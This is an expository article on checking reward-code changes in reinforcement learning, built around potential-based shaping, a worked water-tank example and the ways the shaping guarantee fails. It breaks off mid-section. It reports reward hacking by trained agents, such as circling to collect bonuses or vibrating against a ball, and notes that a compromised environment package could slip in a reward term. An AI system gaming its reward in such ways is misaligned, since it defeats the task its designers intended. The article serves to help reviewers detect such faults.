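# Checking reward code changes with potential-based shaping and reward distances

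## Reward code and the question a reviewer has to answer

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The engineer writes a program that scores every step, rather than specifying what the controller should do in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the controller to maximize the total score. The score is the reward, and the program that computes it is the reward code. Applications include traffic control, drone navigation and power grids.

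Engineers change reward code over the life of a project, for example by adding a bonus to speed up learning or a penalty to protect a valve, and a colleague reviews each change. This is harder than reviewing ordinary software, where the reviewer can trace what a new line does when it runs. A new line of reward code only outputs a number, and its real consequence is the behaviour the system learns over thousands of rounds of training to earn more of that number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training optimises the reward as implemented, even if the designer intended something else. When the result is bad, it is usually called reward hacking, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the trained system is often optimising the objective exactly as specified, rather than cheating as the name suggests.

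Two pieces of theory can help the reviewer. Potential-based shaping (1999) identifies a family of added terms that leave the best behaviour unchanged. Reward distances, the best known of which are EPIC (2020), DARD (2022) and STARC (2023), measure how far apart two rewards are while ignoring differences that come from shaping. It is much less clear that either tool can flag a single added line that adds reward only under some rare condition. Discussing that requires a few definitions and a task small enough to check by hand.

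### A tank with one valve

A water tank has a level, which is either normal or low, and a maintenance flag, which is either on or off. At each step the flag is on with probability p, whatever the controller does. The controller can either "hold", which makes the next level normal, or "open", which makes it low. The reward code is one line that returns +1 if the next level is normal and −1 if it is low.

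The standard model for a task like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by six ingredients, and the tank has all of them:

- a set of states (four here, since each of the two levels can occur with the flag on or off);
- a set of actions (hold and open);
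- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action;
- a start distribution (let the tank start at the normal level, with the flag on with probability p);
- a reward R(s, a, s') for the transition from state s to state s' by action a;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which is 0.99 for the tank.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. At γ = 0.3, a reward five steps away counts for about 0.24%. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose to plant a bug in a small treasure-hunting task by setting γ to 0.3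 instead of 0.99. They expect the agent to settle for minor treasures close by.

The return depends on chance, through the flag and any randomness in the policy, so we score a policy π by its expected return, J(π). A controller that always holds the tank gets a reward of +1 at every step, so its expected return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A controller that always opens gets −100, and one that tosses a fair coin gets 0. If the flag is on with probability p at each step, a controller that opens when the flag is on and holds otherwise averages 1 − 2p per step. Its expected return is therefore 100(1 − 2p), which is 98 when p = 0.01.

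The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which here is to hold in every state. The policy ordering ranks all policies by J. Always hold comes first (100), followed by hold unless the flag is on (98, for that p), the coin (0), and always open (−100), with every other policy somewhere in between. Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently.

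Regret measures the return lost under the reward we care about when we optimise a different one. Suppose training on an edited reward produces a policy π₂, and the original reward is still the right measure of success. The regret is J(always hold) − J(π₂), with both terms computed under the original reward. If the edit produced a controller that always opens, the regret would be 200, the whole range from best to worst. If it produced one that opens only when the flag is on, the regret would be 200p, or 2 at p = 0.01.

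### How training turns the reward into a policy

Q-learning, one of the oldest training algorithms, shows the mechanism most plainly. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it nudges one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state.

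With α = 0.3 and every table entry starting at zero, the controller holds at the normal level with the flag off, receives +1, and the entry for holding rises to 0.3. If it holds again, the entry rises to about 0.6, partly from the new +1 and partly because the next state now has a positive value. Opening once moves the entry for opening to a negative number or a smaller positive one, depending on when it happens. With enough tries of both actions and a learning rate that shrinks over time, the entries settle at 100 for holding and 98 for opening. The gap is only 2 because a controller that opens once can go back to holding on the next step. The finished policy takes the action with the larger entry.

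The reward code enters this rule only through r, so comments, variable names and the intention behind a line have no effect. The effect of a new term depends on how often a policy can collect it, how much reward it loses elsewhere by doing so, and how far in the future the term is collected. A reviewer can't see any of this from the line alone.

### Why size and wording mislead

The size of a change to a reward doesn't show whether the change is safe, because two rewards can be numerically far apart and rank all policies identically, or very close and rank them in opposite order (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*). Multiplying the tank's reward by 1,000 changes every transition by 999, but the ranking stays the same and holding remains the best policy. Adding a flat 1,000 to every step also preserves the ranking, because each policy's return rises by the same 100,000. But if the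 original rewards had been +0.001 and −0.001, swapping their signs would change no transition by more than 0.002 and would turn the best policy into the worst.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave an extra 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting the bonus and finished the task about 5% of the time, while agents trained on a hand-written reward finished it every time. The bonus caused this failure because the agent could collect it repeatedly, even though 0.02 looks negligible in a diff.

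A bonus can sound helpful and still produce the wrong behaviour. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot whose designers want it to score goals and add a reward for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. The slides also describe a bicycle rider given a bonus for staying balanced. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy under that reward may be to ride in circles. A reviewer who asked only whether the rewarded behaviour was desirable would have passed both bonuses. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which introduced potential-based shaping, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that lack the potential-based form.

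Rachum and colleagues' proposed benchmark, which has no results yet, includes the same difficulty. They plan to inject faults into working training setups as ordinary code diffs. One is a step penalty that gives an agent more reward for hovering near small treasures. Another is a reward fault in a simulated data centre that leads the cooling controller to swing its setpoints back and forth. They chose faults that require reasoning about behaviour to diagnose, "not just code inspection".

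### How an unwanted term gets in

Most unwanted terms are probably plain mistakes. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) catalogues real faults in reinforcement learning projects, drawn from 2,787 posts and code-repository records. Its branch for the reward function includes rewards that leave part of the agent's possible behaviour unscored and rewards that balance several goals badly. For instance, a walking robot needs a reward for speed and penalties for vibration and energy use, and developers have to set the weights of these terms by hand.

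Language models now write reward functions, and Wang and colleagues note that the terms in their generated functions are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Attackers could also tamper with reward code. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fox in the Henhouse* that teams commonly download ready-made agents and environments. Their attack works through a downloaded agent and never touches the reward code, but an environment package often includes reward code, so a compromised package could add a term that nobody on the team wrote.

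Whether a flaw in the reward code is accidental or deliberate matters less to the reviewer than it might seem. Both can produce the same line, so the check has to work on the code as written.

### Four proposed changes to the tank

The added term, F(s, a, s'), is the new reward minus the old one. F is a conditional term if it is non-zero only when a stated condition on the transition holds, and that condition is its trigger condition. Suppose the tank's reviewer receives four proposals.

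- Change 1 adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is 5 for the normal level and 0 for the low level. Its author wants the controller to get an earlier signal about the level.
- Change 2 adds 3 whenever the level goes from low to normal, as a bonus for recovery.
- Change 3 adds 10 for opening while the flag is on. The stated purpose is to encourage flushing during maintenance.
- Change 4 subtracts 0.5 for opening, to account for wear on the valve.

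The flag in Change 3 shows when the controller acts. The table gives the complete reward for every kind of transition, before and after each change.

| Level, action and next level | Original | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal, hold, normal | +1 | +0.95 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| normal, open, low | −1 | −6 | −1 | −1 (flag off), +9 (flag on) | −1.5 |
| low, hold, normal | +1 | +5.95 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
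| low, open, low | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 (flag off), +9 (flag on) | −1.5 |

Change 3 adds or subtracts the largest number, followed by Changes 1, 2 and 4, in that order. Change 1 alters three of the four rows and is the hardest to explain in a sentence. A busy colleague might accept the reason given for each change.

### The review question

The reviewer's question has three parts:

1. Does the change alter the best policy?
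2. Does it alter the policy that training finds?
3. Can the reviewer tell without training a controller?

The first two are easy to confuse, and an experiment by Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows why they should be kept separate. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. It gets 10 for reaching the opposite corner, −10 for falling into either of two pits, which ends the run, and −0.1 for any other step. The goal is eight steps from the start, and the nearest pit is four. With γ = 0.95, the shortest path to the goal has a discounted return of 6.38.

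Jueng then changed only the reward for the pit. At +5, walking into the pit is worth about 4.0, so the best policy still goes to the goal. Yet the agent, trained with Q-learning, ended up in the pit in all ten training runs. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. At +20, the pit is worth 16.86 and the best policy walks into it, as the agent did in all ten runs. The two failures look the same from the outside, but at +5 training missed a best policy that was still intact, while at +20 it worked properly on a bad reward. Jueng admits to having first misread the +5 case as reward hacking.

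The edit at +5 kept the same best policy but changed the order of the policies below it. Under the original reward, the pit route was worth about −8.9, less than wandering the grid forever, which was worth −2. After the edit, the pit route ranked well above wandering and below only the routes that reach the goal. A reviewer who checks only the best policy will miss this change, which matters because training often stops short of the best policy.

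The crossover is at a pit reward of 7.774, which depends on the two path lengths, the step cost and the discount factor. None of these appear in the edited line. Jueng could find the crossover because the best policy can be calculated exactly for a grid of 25 cells, as it can for the tank. This usually isn't possible for a plant with dozens of continuous sensor readings, and there the third part of the question becomes difficult.

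A reviewer could train on the new reward and look at the result, but *STARC* raises two objections to judging a reward learned from data this way, and both apply to a code change. Training takes a lot of compute, and the result doesn't separate faults in the reward from faults in the training, which is the confusion Jueng ran into. Replaying old logs through the new code takes far less compute, but it only tests the situations in the logs, and a controller trained on the new reward may reach others. In the tank example, the current controller starts at the normal level and always holds. Changes 2, 3 and 4 add exactly zero on every step of its log, so replay would reveal only Change 1, as a loss of 0.05 per step.

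## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the best policies unchanged

Change 1 is harmless, although it looks like the most invasive of the four proposals for the tank. The reason does not depend on how the tank works.

A potential function Φ gives every state a number, which the engineer can choose freely. Potential-based shaping adds F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. This is the discounted potential of the state the controller enters minus the potential of the state it leaves.

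Ng and colleagues proved a theorem about such terms. Suppose the task has finitely many states, the discount factor is below 1 and R is the original reward. The course notes *Inverse RL* give the two halves of the theorem as follows:

- Sufficiency: if some potential function Φ satisfies F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for every transition, then R and R + F have the same optimal policies, whatever R and the transition probabilities are.
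- Necessity: if no such Φ exists, then there are some transition probabilities and some base reward R for which no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

The sufficiency half of the shaping theorem predates Ng and colleagues' work. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit a similar result to Porteus (1975), who called it the transformation method. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, Porteus looked for ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that is easier to solve. Ng and colleagues proved the result again for reinforcement learning and added the necessity half. Bahrpeyma's review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still treats the guarantee as settled for a potential that stays fixed during training.

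### Adding up a whole run

The shortest proof of sufficiency adds up the shaping terms over a run. If the run visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they contribute this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state, and after T steps only the two ends are left:

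γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to get from one place to another doesn't depend on the path. For a run that goes on for ever, the first term shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded. (Runs that stop at a terminal state or a time limit need extra conditions.) The second term depends only on the starting state, which the controller doesn't choose. Every policy's expected return therefore moves by the same amount:

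J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

This result is stronger than the theorem's guarantee because shaping preserves the ordering of all policies and the size of the gap between any two.

The tank starts at the normal level, where Change 1 sets Φ to 5, so every policy should lose exactly 5. Always holding now earns 0.95 per step, for a total of 95 instead of 100. Always opening earns −6 once and −1 per step from then on, for a total of −105 instead of −100. The coin toss drops from 0 to −5. The loss of 0.05 per step in the replayed log adds up to 5 over the run, the same amount that any other policy would lose.

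### The same result, one decision at a time

A second proof works with Q-values, and it shows why no single decision changes. Write Q*(s, a) for the entries that the Q-learning table eventually settles at. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s') and take it away again, which changes nothing:

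Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms inside the expectation are the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as the Q-values. Because that equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The shift Φ(s) depends only on the state, so it changes the value of every action in that state by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. At the tank's normal level, Change 1 lowers the value of holding from 100 to 95 and the value of opening from 98 to 93. At the low level, where Φ is zero, the values stay at 100 and 98. Holding is still worth 2 more than opening at both levels.

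The Q-values of any other policy shift in the same way, so Ng and colleagues' result also covers near-optimal policies. For example, a policy that falls 3 short of the best under the shaped reward falls short by the same amount under the original. So a potential-based term, unlike the pit edit in Jueng's grid, can't reorder the policies below the best one.

### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

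The standard example of a bonus that isn't potential-based comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a learner had to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward when it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty when it headed away.

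Slides by Toryn Klassen (2016) on the work of Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a few positions in a row and a goal worth 100 at the end. Every step has a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore give a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. Without discounting, the learner can repeat this forever and collect far more than 100. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the step back also loses 3, and the two steps total −2, the same as without a bonus.

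Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the trap in a 20-by-20 grid. The goal was in the bottom right corner, and the agent got an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent's average performance got worse as training went on, because it found a loop that kept earning it the extra reward. When they converted this extra reward into a potential-based form, the agent learned faster than it did without any extra reward.

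According to *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), the shaping rewards around any loop must add up to zero in tasks without discounting. The equivalent condition with discounting is that a potential-based term must add the same discounted total to any two routes with the same start state, end state and number of steps.

Change 2, the bonus of 3 for recovering from low to normal, fails this check. Starting at the normal level, the controller can hold twice, or open once and then hold. Either way, the tank is at normal after two steps. Change 2 adds nothing to the first route and 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 to the second.

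That is enough to flip the policy. Holding twice earns 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, while opening and recovering earns −1 + 0.99 × (1 + 3) = 2.96, so the controller does better by lowering the level, recovering, and starting again. For a general bonus b, the detour wins when

−1 + γ(1 + b) > 1 + γ

which simplifies to b > 2/γ, or about 2.02. At b = 3, alternating for ever has an expected return of about 148.7 under the edited reward, against 100 for holding. Under the original reward it is worth about −0.5, so the regret is about 100.5, or half the range between the best and worst policies.

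Change 2 could have included the bonus without this effect. For a potential-based term to add 3 for recovering and nothing for staying low, Φ(low) must be 0 and Φ(normal) must be 3/0.99, or about 3.03. These values determine how much the term adds on the other two moves.

| Move | Change 2 adds | Potential-based version adds |
|---|---|---|
| low to normal | +3 | +3 |
| low to low | 0 | 0 |
| normal to low | 0 | −3.03 |
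| normal to normal | 0 | −0.03 |

The penalty of 3.03 for leaving the normal level removes the gain from the detour. With the penalty of 0.03 for staying there, holding and the detour lose exactly the same amount over two steps, about 0.06. An engineer who wants to reward recovery is unlikely to think of either penalty, and the second even looks like a mistake because it penalises the desired behaviour of keeping the tank at its normal level.

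### What the necessity half does and doesn't say

If the recovery bonus were 1 instead of 3, it would still not come from a potential, but always holding would remain the best policy because 1 is less than 2.02. This is consistent with the theorem, because the necessity half only implies that such a term changes the best policy for some plant and some base reward, and the plant under review may not be one of them. Ng and colleagues include this condition in their abstract, saying that any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

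When an added term gives different rewards to two actions with the same outcome, it is easy to build a plant and base reward for which the term changes the best action. For example, a term might add 0.1 for pressing the left button and nothing for pressing the right one, in a plant where both buttons lead to the same next state. If the base reward gives the right button 0.05 more, the right button is better under the base reward, but adding the term makes the left one better.

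If the term depends only on the two states, the construction takes a little more work:

1. Pick a state z where the plant can stay, and look only at moves into z, including staying there. Exactly one potential function matches the term on all of these moves.
2. By assumption no potential function matches the term everywhere, so this one must fail on some other move, from x to y.
3. Compare going from x straight to z with going from x to y and then to z, and then staying at z in both cases. The discounted totals of the added term differ by exactly the amount of the mismatch in step 2.
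4. Imagine a plant where the controller at x can choose between these two routes, and a base reward that favours the route with the smaller total by half the difference. The added term outweighs the base reward and reverses the choice.

The tank with Change 2 has this structure, with the normal level as both z and x and the low level as y. The added term favours the detour by 0.99b and the base reward favours holding by 2, so the detour is better overall at b = 3 and holding is better at b = 1.

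But that margin of 2 depends on a different line of the reward code. Suppose the team approves a bonus of 1, and someone later changes the reward for a low level from −1 to +0.5. The margin falls to 0.5, which is less than the 0.99 the bonus is worth, so the best policy now alternates even though the recovery bonus hasn't changed. A potential-based term is safe from this kind of interaction because the sufficiency half holds for every base reward. Even when the smaller bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, it can change the ranking of the other policies. Under the original reward, alternating (−0.5) ranks just below the coin toss (0), but with a bonus of 1 it ranks well above it (49.2 against 24.75).

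The way the plant works can also make a term harmless. Suppose a change adds 5 to the reward whenever the maintenance flag is on at the next step. No potential function produces this term, but the controller can't affect the flag, so every policy gains the same 500p on average and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the controller could switch the flag on, the same term would reward it for doing so.

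The 1999 proof that only potential-based terms are safe assumes that any state might lead to any other. For a robot on a grid, this includes jumping from one corner to the opposite one. The proof leaves open how much a reviewer would need to know about the environment before other terms become safe. Jenner and colleagues prove the same result under a weaker assumption. Some transitions can be known to be impossible, as long as different actions might lead to different next states wherever more than one is possible. This covers an engineer who knows that the robot moves one cell at a time but isn't sure where the walls are or how noisy the motors are. For that engineer, potential-based shaping is still the only kind of added term that is safe across all the remaining possibilities. An engineer who knows the task completely has more options, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterise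 the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The cart-pole experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues shows that the harm from a bonus that isn't potential-based depends on the task. The learner has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and it received a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction of the lean. This bonus did much less damage than the one in their grid, which also wasn't potential-based. Collecting the bonus repeatedly also keeps the episode going, which is the aim in cart-pole. In theory, the bonus still changed the best policy, because a controller that keeps the pole perfectly motionless never earns it.

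A reviewer who finds a potential function behind a term can therefore approve the term's effect on the best policy without knowing anything about the plant. Showing that no such function exists doesn't settle whether the best policy changes, because that depends on the plant and the rest of the reward code.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

People add shaping because it changes how training reaches the best policy, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes this precise by comparing two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping term at every step. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the original reward. If they go through the same experiences with the same learning rate, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

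The proof is by induction. Suppose the second table has been higher by Φ(s) in every state so far. On the next step, the first agent corrects its entry by α times

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The second agent makes the same correction without the shaping term because its table entries are higher. Its entries for the next state are higher than the first agent's by Φ(s'), which adds γΦ(s') to the correction, and the entry it is correcting is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). Since both agents change their entries by the same amount, the difference between the tables is still Φ(s).

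Suppose α = 0.3 in the tank example and the flag stays off. With Change 1 and a table that starts at zero, the first hold at the normal level earns 0.95 and moves the entry to 0.285. A second hold moves it to about 0.569. With the original reward and a table that starts at 5 for the normal level, the same two holds move the entry to 5.285 and then to about 5.569.

For the two agents to also behave alike, their choices must depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Wiewiora notes that this is true of almost all policies used in reinforcement learning. These include the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value; ε-greedy, which does the same but occasionally picks at random; and softmax, which turns the differences into probabilities. The result extends from Q-learning to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which update their estimates in a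 similar way. It assumes a learner with a separate entry for each state, and Wiewiora left continuous states for later work.

The starting values can matter a lot early on. With the original reward and a table of zeros, one try of each action at the normal level gives 0.3 for holding and −0.3 for opening. With Change 1, the entries are 0.285 and −1.8. The gap grows from 0.6 to about 2.1, so a softmax learner would then open less often. In the long run, the gap settles at 2 with either reward.

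A potential can also favour the wrong states. Suppose Change 1 had swapped the levels, setting Φ to 5 for low and 0 for normal. One try of each action would then give 0.3 for holding and about 1.19 for opening, and the learner would begin by favouring the low level. The theorem still applies, and the controller would learn to hold with enough training, but with too little it might not. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the learner has to find a goal, the time needed to reach it even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the initial Q-values are too low. In a deterministic task with high enough initial values, it grows only polynomially. Showing that a change has potential form therefore answers the first part of the review question, whether the best policy changes, but not the second, whether training finds a different one.

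The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, V*(s), because the learner would then start with the right answer. In the tank, V* is 100 everywhere. A constant potential of 100 lowers every reward by 1, so holding earns 0 and opening earns −2, and the learner can pick the right action from the immediate reward alone. On a real task, nobody knows V* before training, so engineers have to estimate it. Ng and colleagues estimated it for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, their potential also depended on how many flags it had collected. A bonus for reaching a subgoal can therefore be potential-based, provided the state records which subgoals are complete.

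For a learner that stores its Q-values in a table, Wiewiora recommends adding Φ to the initial Q-values instead of changing the reward, so the reviewer would have no change to the reward code to check. Many controllers use a neural network, which has no table to fill in, so shaping terms still appear in reward code.

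## Conditions under which the shaping guarantee fails

Reward code can add a term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and still change the best policy. The proof depends on these terms cancelling along a run, which happens only if the reward code and the training algorithm use the same discount factor, use the same potential for a state when the controller enters it and when it leaves, and treat the end of the run the same way. The potential must also depend only on the state. With several learners, only a weaker guarantee holds.

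### Terminal states

The shaping terms of a run add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run stops at a terminal state, the γ^T Φ(s_T) term remains, and its size depends on where and when the run stopped. The usual remedy is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. According to Bahrpeyma, Grześ (2017) showed that breaking this rule changes the solution the learner converges to.

Suppose the tank has a third action, "shut down", which ends the run with a reward of 0. Holding forever is still worth 100, so shutting down is a bad choice. Suppose the code also assigns the shut-down state a potential of K. Shutting down at the first step then earns 0.99K − Φ(normal), while holding forever earns 100 − Φ(normal). If K is above about 101, the best policy is to shut down immediately.

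Even a constant potential can cause this problem. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) built a potential from a language model's estimates of progress. They checked the theorem on a three-state chain with γ = 0.9. Moving forward twice reaches the terminal state, and the second move earns a reward of 1. The other action, "stay", gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. The best policy was the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the base reward.

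With a potential of 1 everywhere, the reported best value falls from 0.9 to 0.71. The terminal state must therefore also have had a potential of 1, because 0.9 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.71. With a terminal potential of zero, the value would have been −0.1. The nonzero terminal potential did no harm in this case, but it would have with a constant potential of −2. Every step would then earn an extra 0.2, and an agent that moved forward and back forever would collect about 1.53, compared with 1.28 for finishing. With the terminal potential set to zero, finishing would be worth 2.9 and the loop would still be worth 1.53.

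The reviewer should check that, on the last step of a run, the code drops γΦ(s') when the environment reports a terminal state, leaving only −Φ(s).

### Time limits

Training code often stops a run after a fixed number of steps, in a nonterminal state that has its own potential. The total shaping reward then includes that potential, discounted by the number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate the size of this extra term for a navigation task with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps. It is at most 0.99^324, or about 4%, of the largest potential. With a limit of ten steps, it could be as much as 90%.

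The effect also depends on how the training algorithm handles the cut-off. Many algorithms add an estimate of what the controller would have earned from the last state onwards. Under the shaped reward, this estimate is lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover. An algorithm that treats the cut-off as a true end of the episode does not add this estimate, so the leftover remains.

If the tank uses the swapped potential (5 for low, 0 for normal) and the algorithm counts nothing after the time limit, opening the valve on the last step loses 2 in base reward but gains 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 from shaping. A controller that observes the time will therefore hold until the last step and then open the valve.

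Setting the potential to zero at the time limit removes the leftover shaping term only if the learning algorithm counts no reward after the limit. If the algorithm estimates future reward, zeroing the potential creates a leftover term of the opposite sign. The reviewer therefore has to compare the shaping code with the training code. If the environment reports time limits and true terminal states through a single flag, the shaping code can't tell them apart.

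### A missing discount factor

In the potential-based version of the recovery bonus, an engineer could remove the charge of 0.03 for staying at the normal level by dropping γ and writing Φ(s') − Φ(s). That is correct if training doesn't discount. If training uses γ = 0.99, the new term splits into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The bracketed term is ordinary shaping and does not change which policy is best. The remaining term, 0.01·Φ(s'), is extra reward that the controller receives at every step while it stays in a state with high potential.

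In the tank example, let Φ(normal) = 0. Leaving out the harmless bracketed term, holding is worth 1 per step and opening is worth −1 + 0.01·Φ(low), so the best policy switches from holding to opening once Φ(low) exceeds 200. At Φ(low) = 250, the first opening earns 249 and each later one earns −1, for a total of 150, compared with 100 for holding. The regret is 200. When γ is included, the first opening earns 246.5 and each later one earns −3.5, for a total of −100, the same total as under the original reward.

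A potential of 250 would be easy to notice next to rewards of 1 and −1. But if the two actions differed by only 0.02 per step, a potential difference of just over 2 would be enough to reverse the original preference. A smaller residue can weaken that preference without reversing it. In the tank, Φ(low) = 100 reduces the advantage of holding from 2 to 1 per step.

A similar residue appears if the reward code has its own copy of γ, and its size is the difference between the two discount factors multiplied by Φ(s'). If the reward code has 0.99 written into it and someone lowers the training discount to 0.95, the residue becomes 0.04·Φ(s'), and the policy flips at a potential of 50 instead of 200. That edit would be in a configuration file, so it wouldn't appear in any diff of the reward code. It's safer if both places read γ from the same variable.

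### Potentials that change during training

Some projects update the potential as training goes on, for example from the learner's own value estimates. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can survive this if the term is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the version in force when the controller leaves s and Φₜ₊₁ is the version in force when it arrives at s'. The next step subtracts Φₜ₊₁(s'), so the terms cancel as before.

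A programmer can easily use the same version of Φ on both sides by mistake. Each update then leaves a remainder equal to the drop in the current state's potential. Suppose Φ(low) is 10 when the controller opens the valve, and an update lowers it to 0 before the controller holds again. The controller receives 9.9 for entering the low level and loses nothing for leaving. The detour reduces base reward by only 2, so any controller that can predict or influence the update gains by taking it.

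The guarantee may not hold even when the formula is correct. Bahrpeyma accepts it for a potential that follows a fixed schedule, as long as the state includes time. If the potential depends on the learner's value estimates, stored experience or current policy, he argues against claiming the guarantee for the original task. It could hold at most for a much larger process that includes the learner.

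Many algorithms save past transitions with their rewards and train on them again later, so the stored shaping rewards become outdated when the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential by asking a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal. They set the potential to zero at terminal states and recompute the stored shaping rewards after each update. They rely on the 2012 result for the claim that the best policy stays the same.

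Bahrpeyma doesn't consider this claim verified. If the code refreshes Φ(s') but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. If it refreshes both, which seems the more natural reading of Müller and Kudenko's algorithm, the stored rewards have the form of ordinary shaping under the latest potential. The learner then solves a series of slightly different tasks with the same best policy, and the 2012 result doesn't cover how training behaves as one task replaces another.

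The method of Hounwanou and colleagues has a related gap. Their language model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current subgoal g. The added term is γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g), with the same subgoal on both sides. When the agent completes g, it might score 1 on g but only 0.1 on the next subgoal. The next step then subtracts 0.1 instead of 1, so the agent keeps a discounted bonus of 0.9 for finishing the subgoal. A true potential-based term would score s' on the new subgoal when the agent arrives there. Their proof treats the terms as if they cancelled, and their three-state check can't reveal the problem because it has no subgoals.

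A program can prevent most of these errors during data collection by saving the potential it used on arriving in a state and subtracting the same number on leaving, instead of recalculating it.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential can also score actions, which makes it possible to recommend one. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a' is the next action. The terms still cancel, but the remainder is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the controller's first action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Q-values shift by a different amount for each action, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them.

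Suppose an engineer tries to recommend holding by giving it a potential of 5 and opening a potential of 0. For a controller that holds from the next step on, the value of holding now falls from 100 to 95, while the value of opening stays at 98. A learner that picks the larger value will open, contrary to the advice. Once it always opens, the values are −100 for opening and −103 for holding, so it keeps opening.

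This problem affects the method Harutyunyan and colleagues used to convert the bonus for moving right or down into a potential-based form. Their potential depends on the action, starts at zero and changes during training. They argued that the shift in the Q-values equals the initial potential, so nothing needs to be added back. Behboudian and colleagues show that this is wrong, because when the return is counted from step t, the leftover term is −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ), which depends on the current potential rather than the initial one.

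The method trains Φ towards the following equation, where A is the original bonus:

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')]

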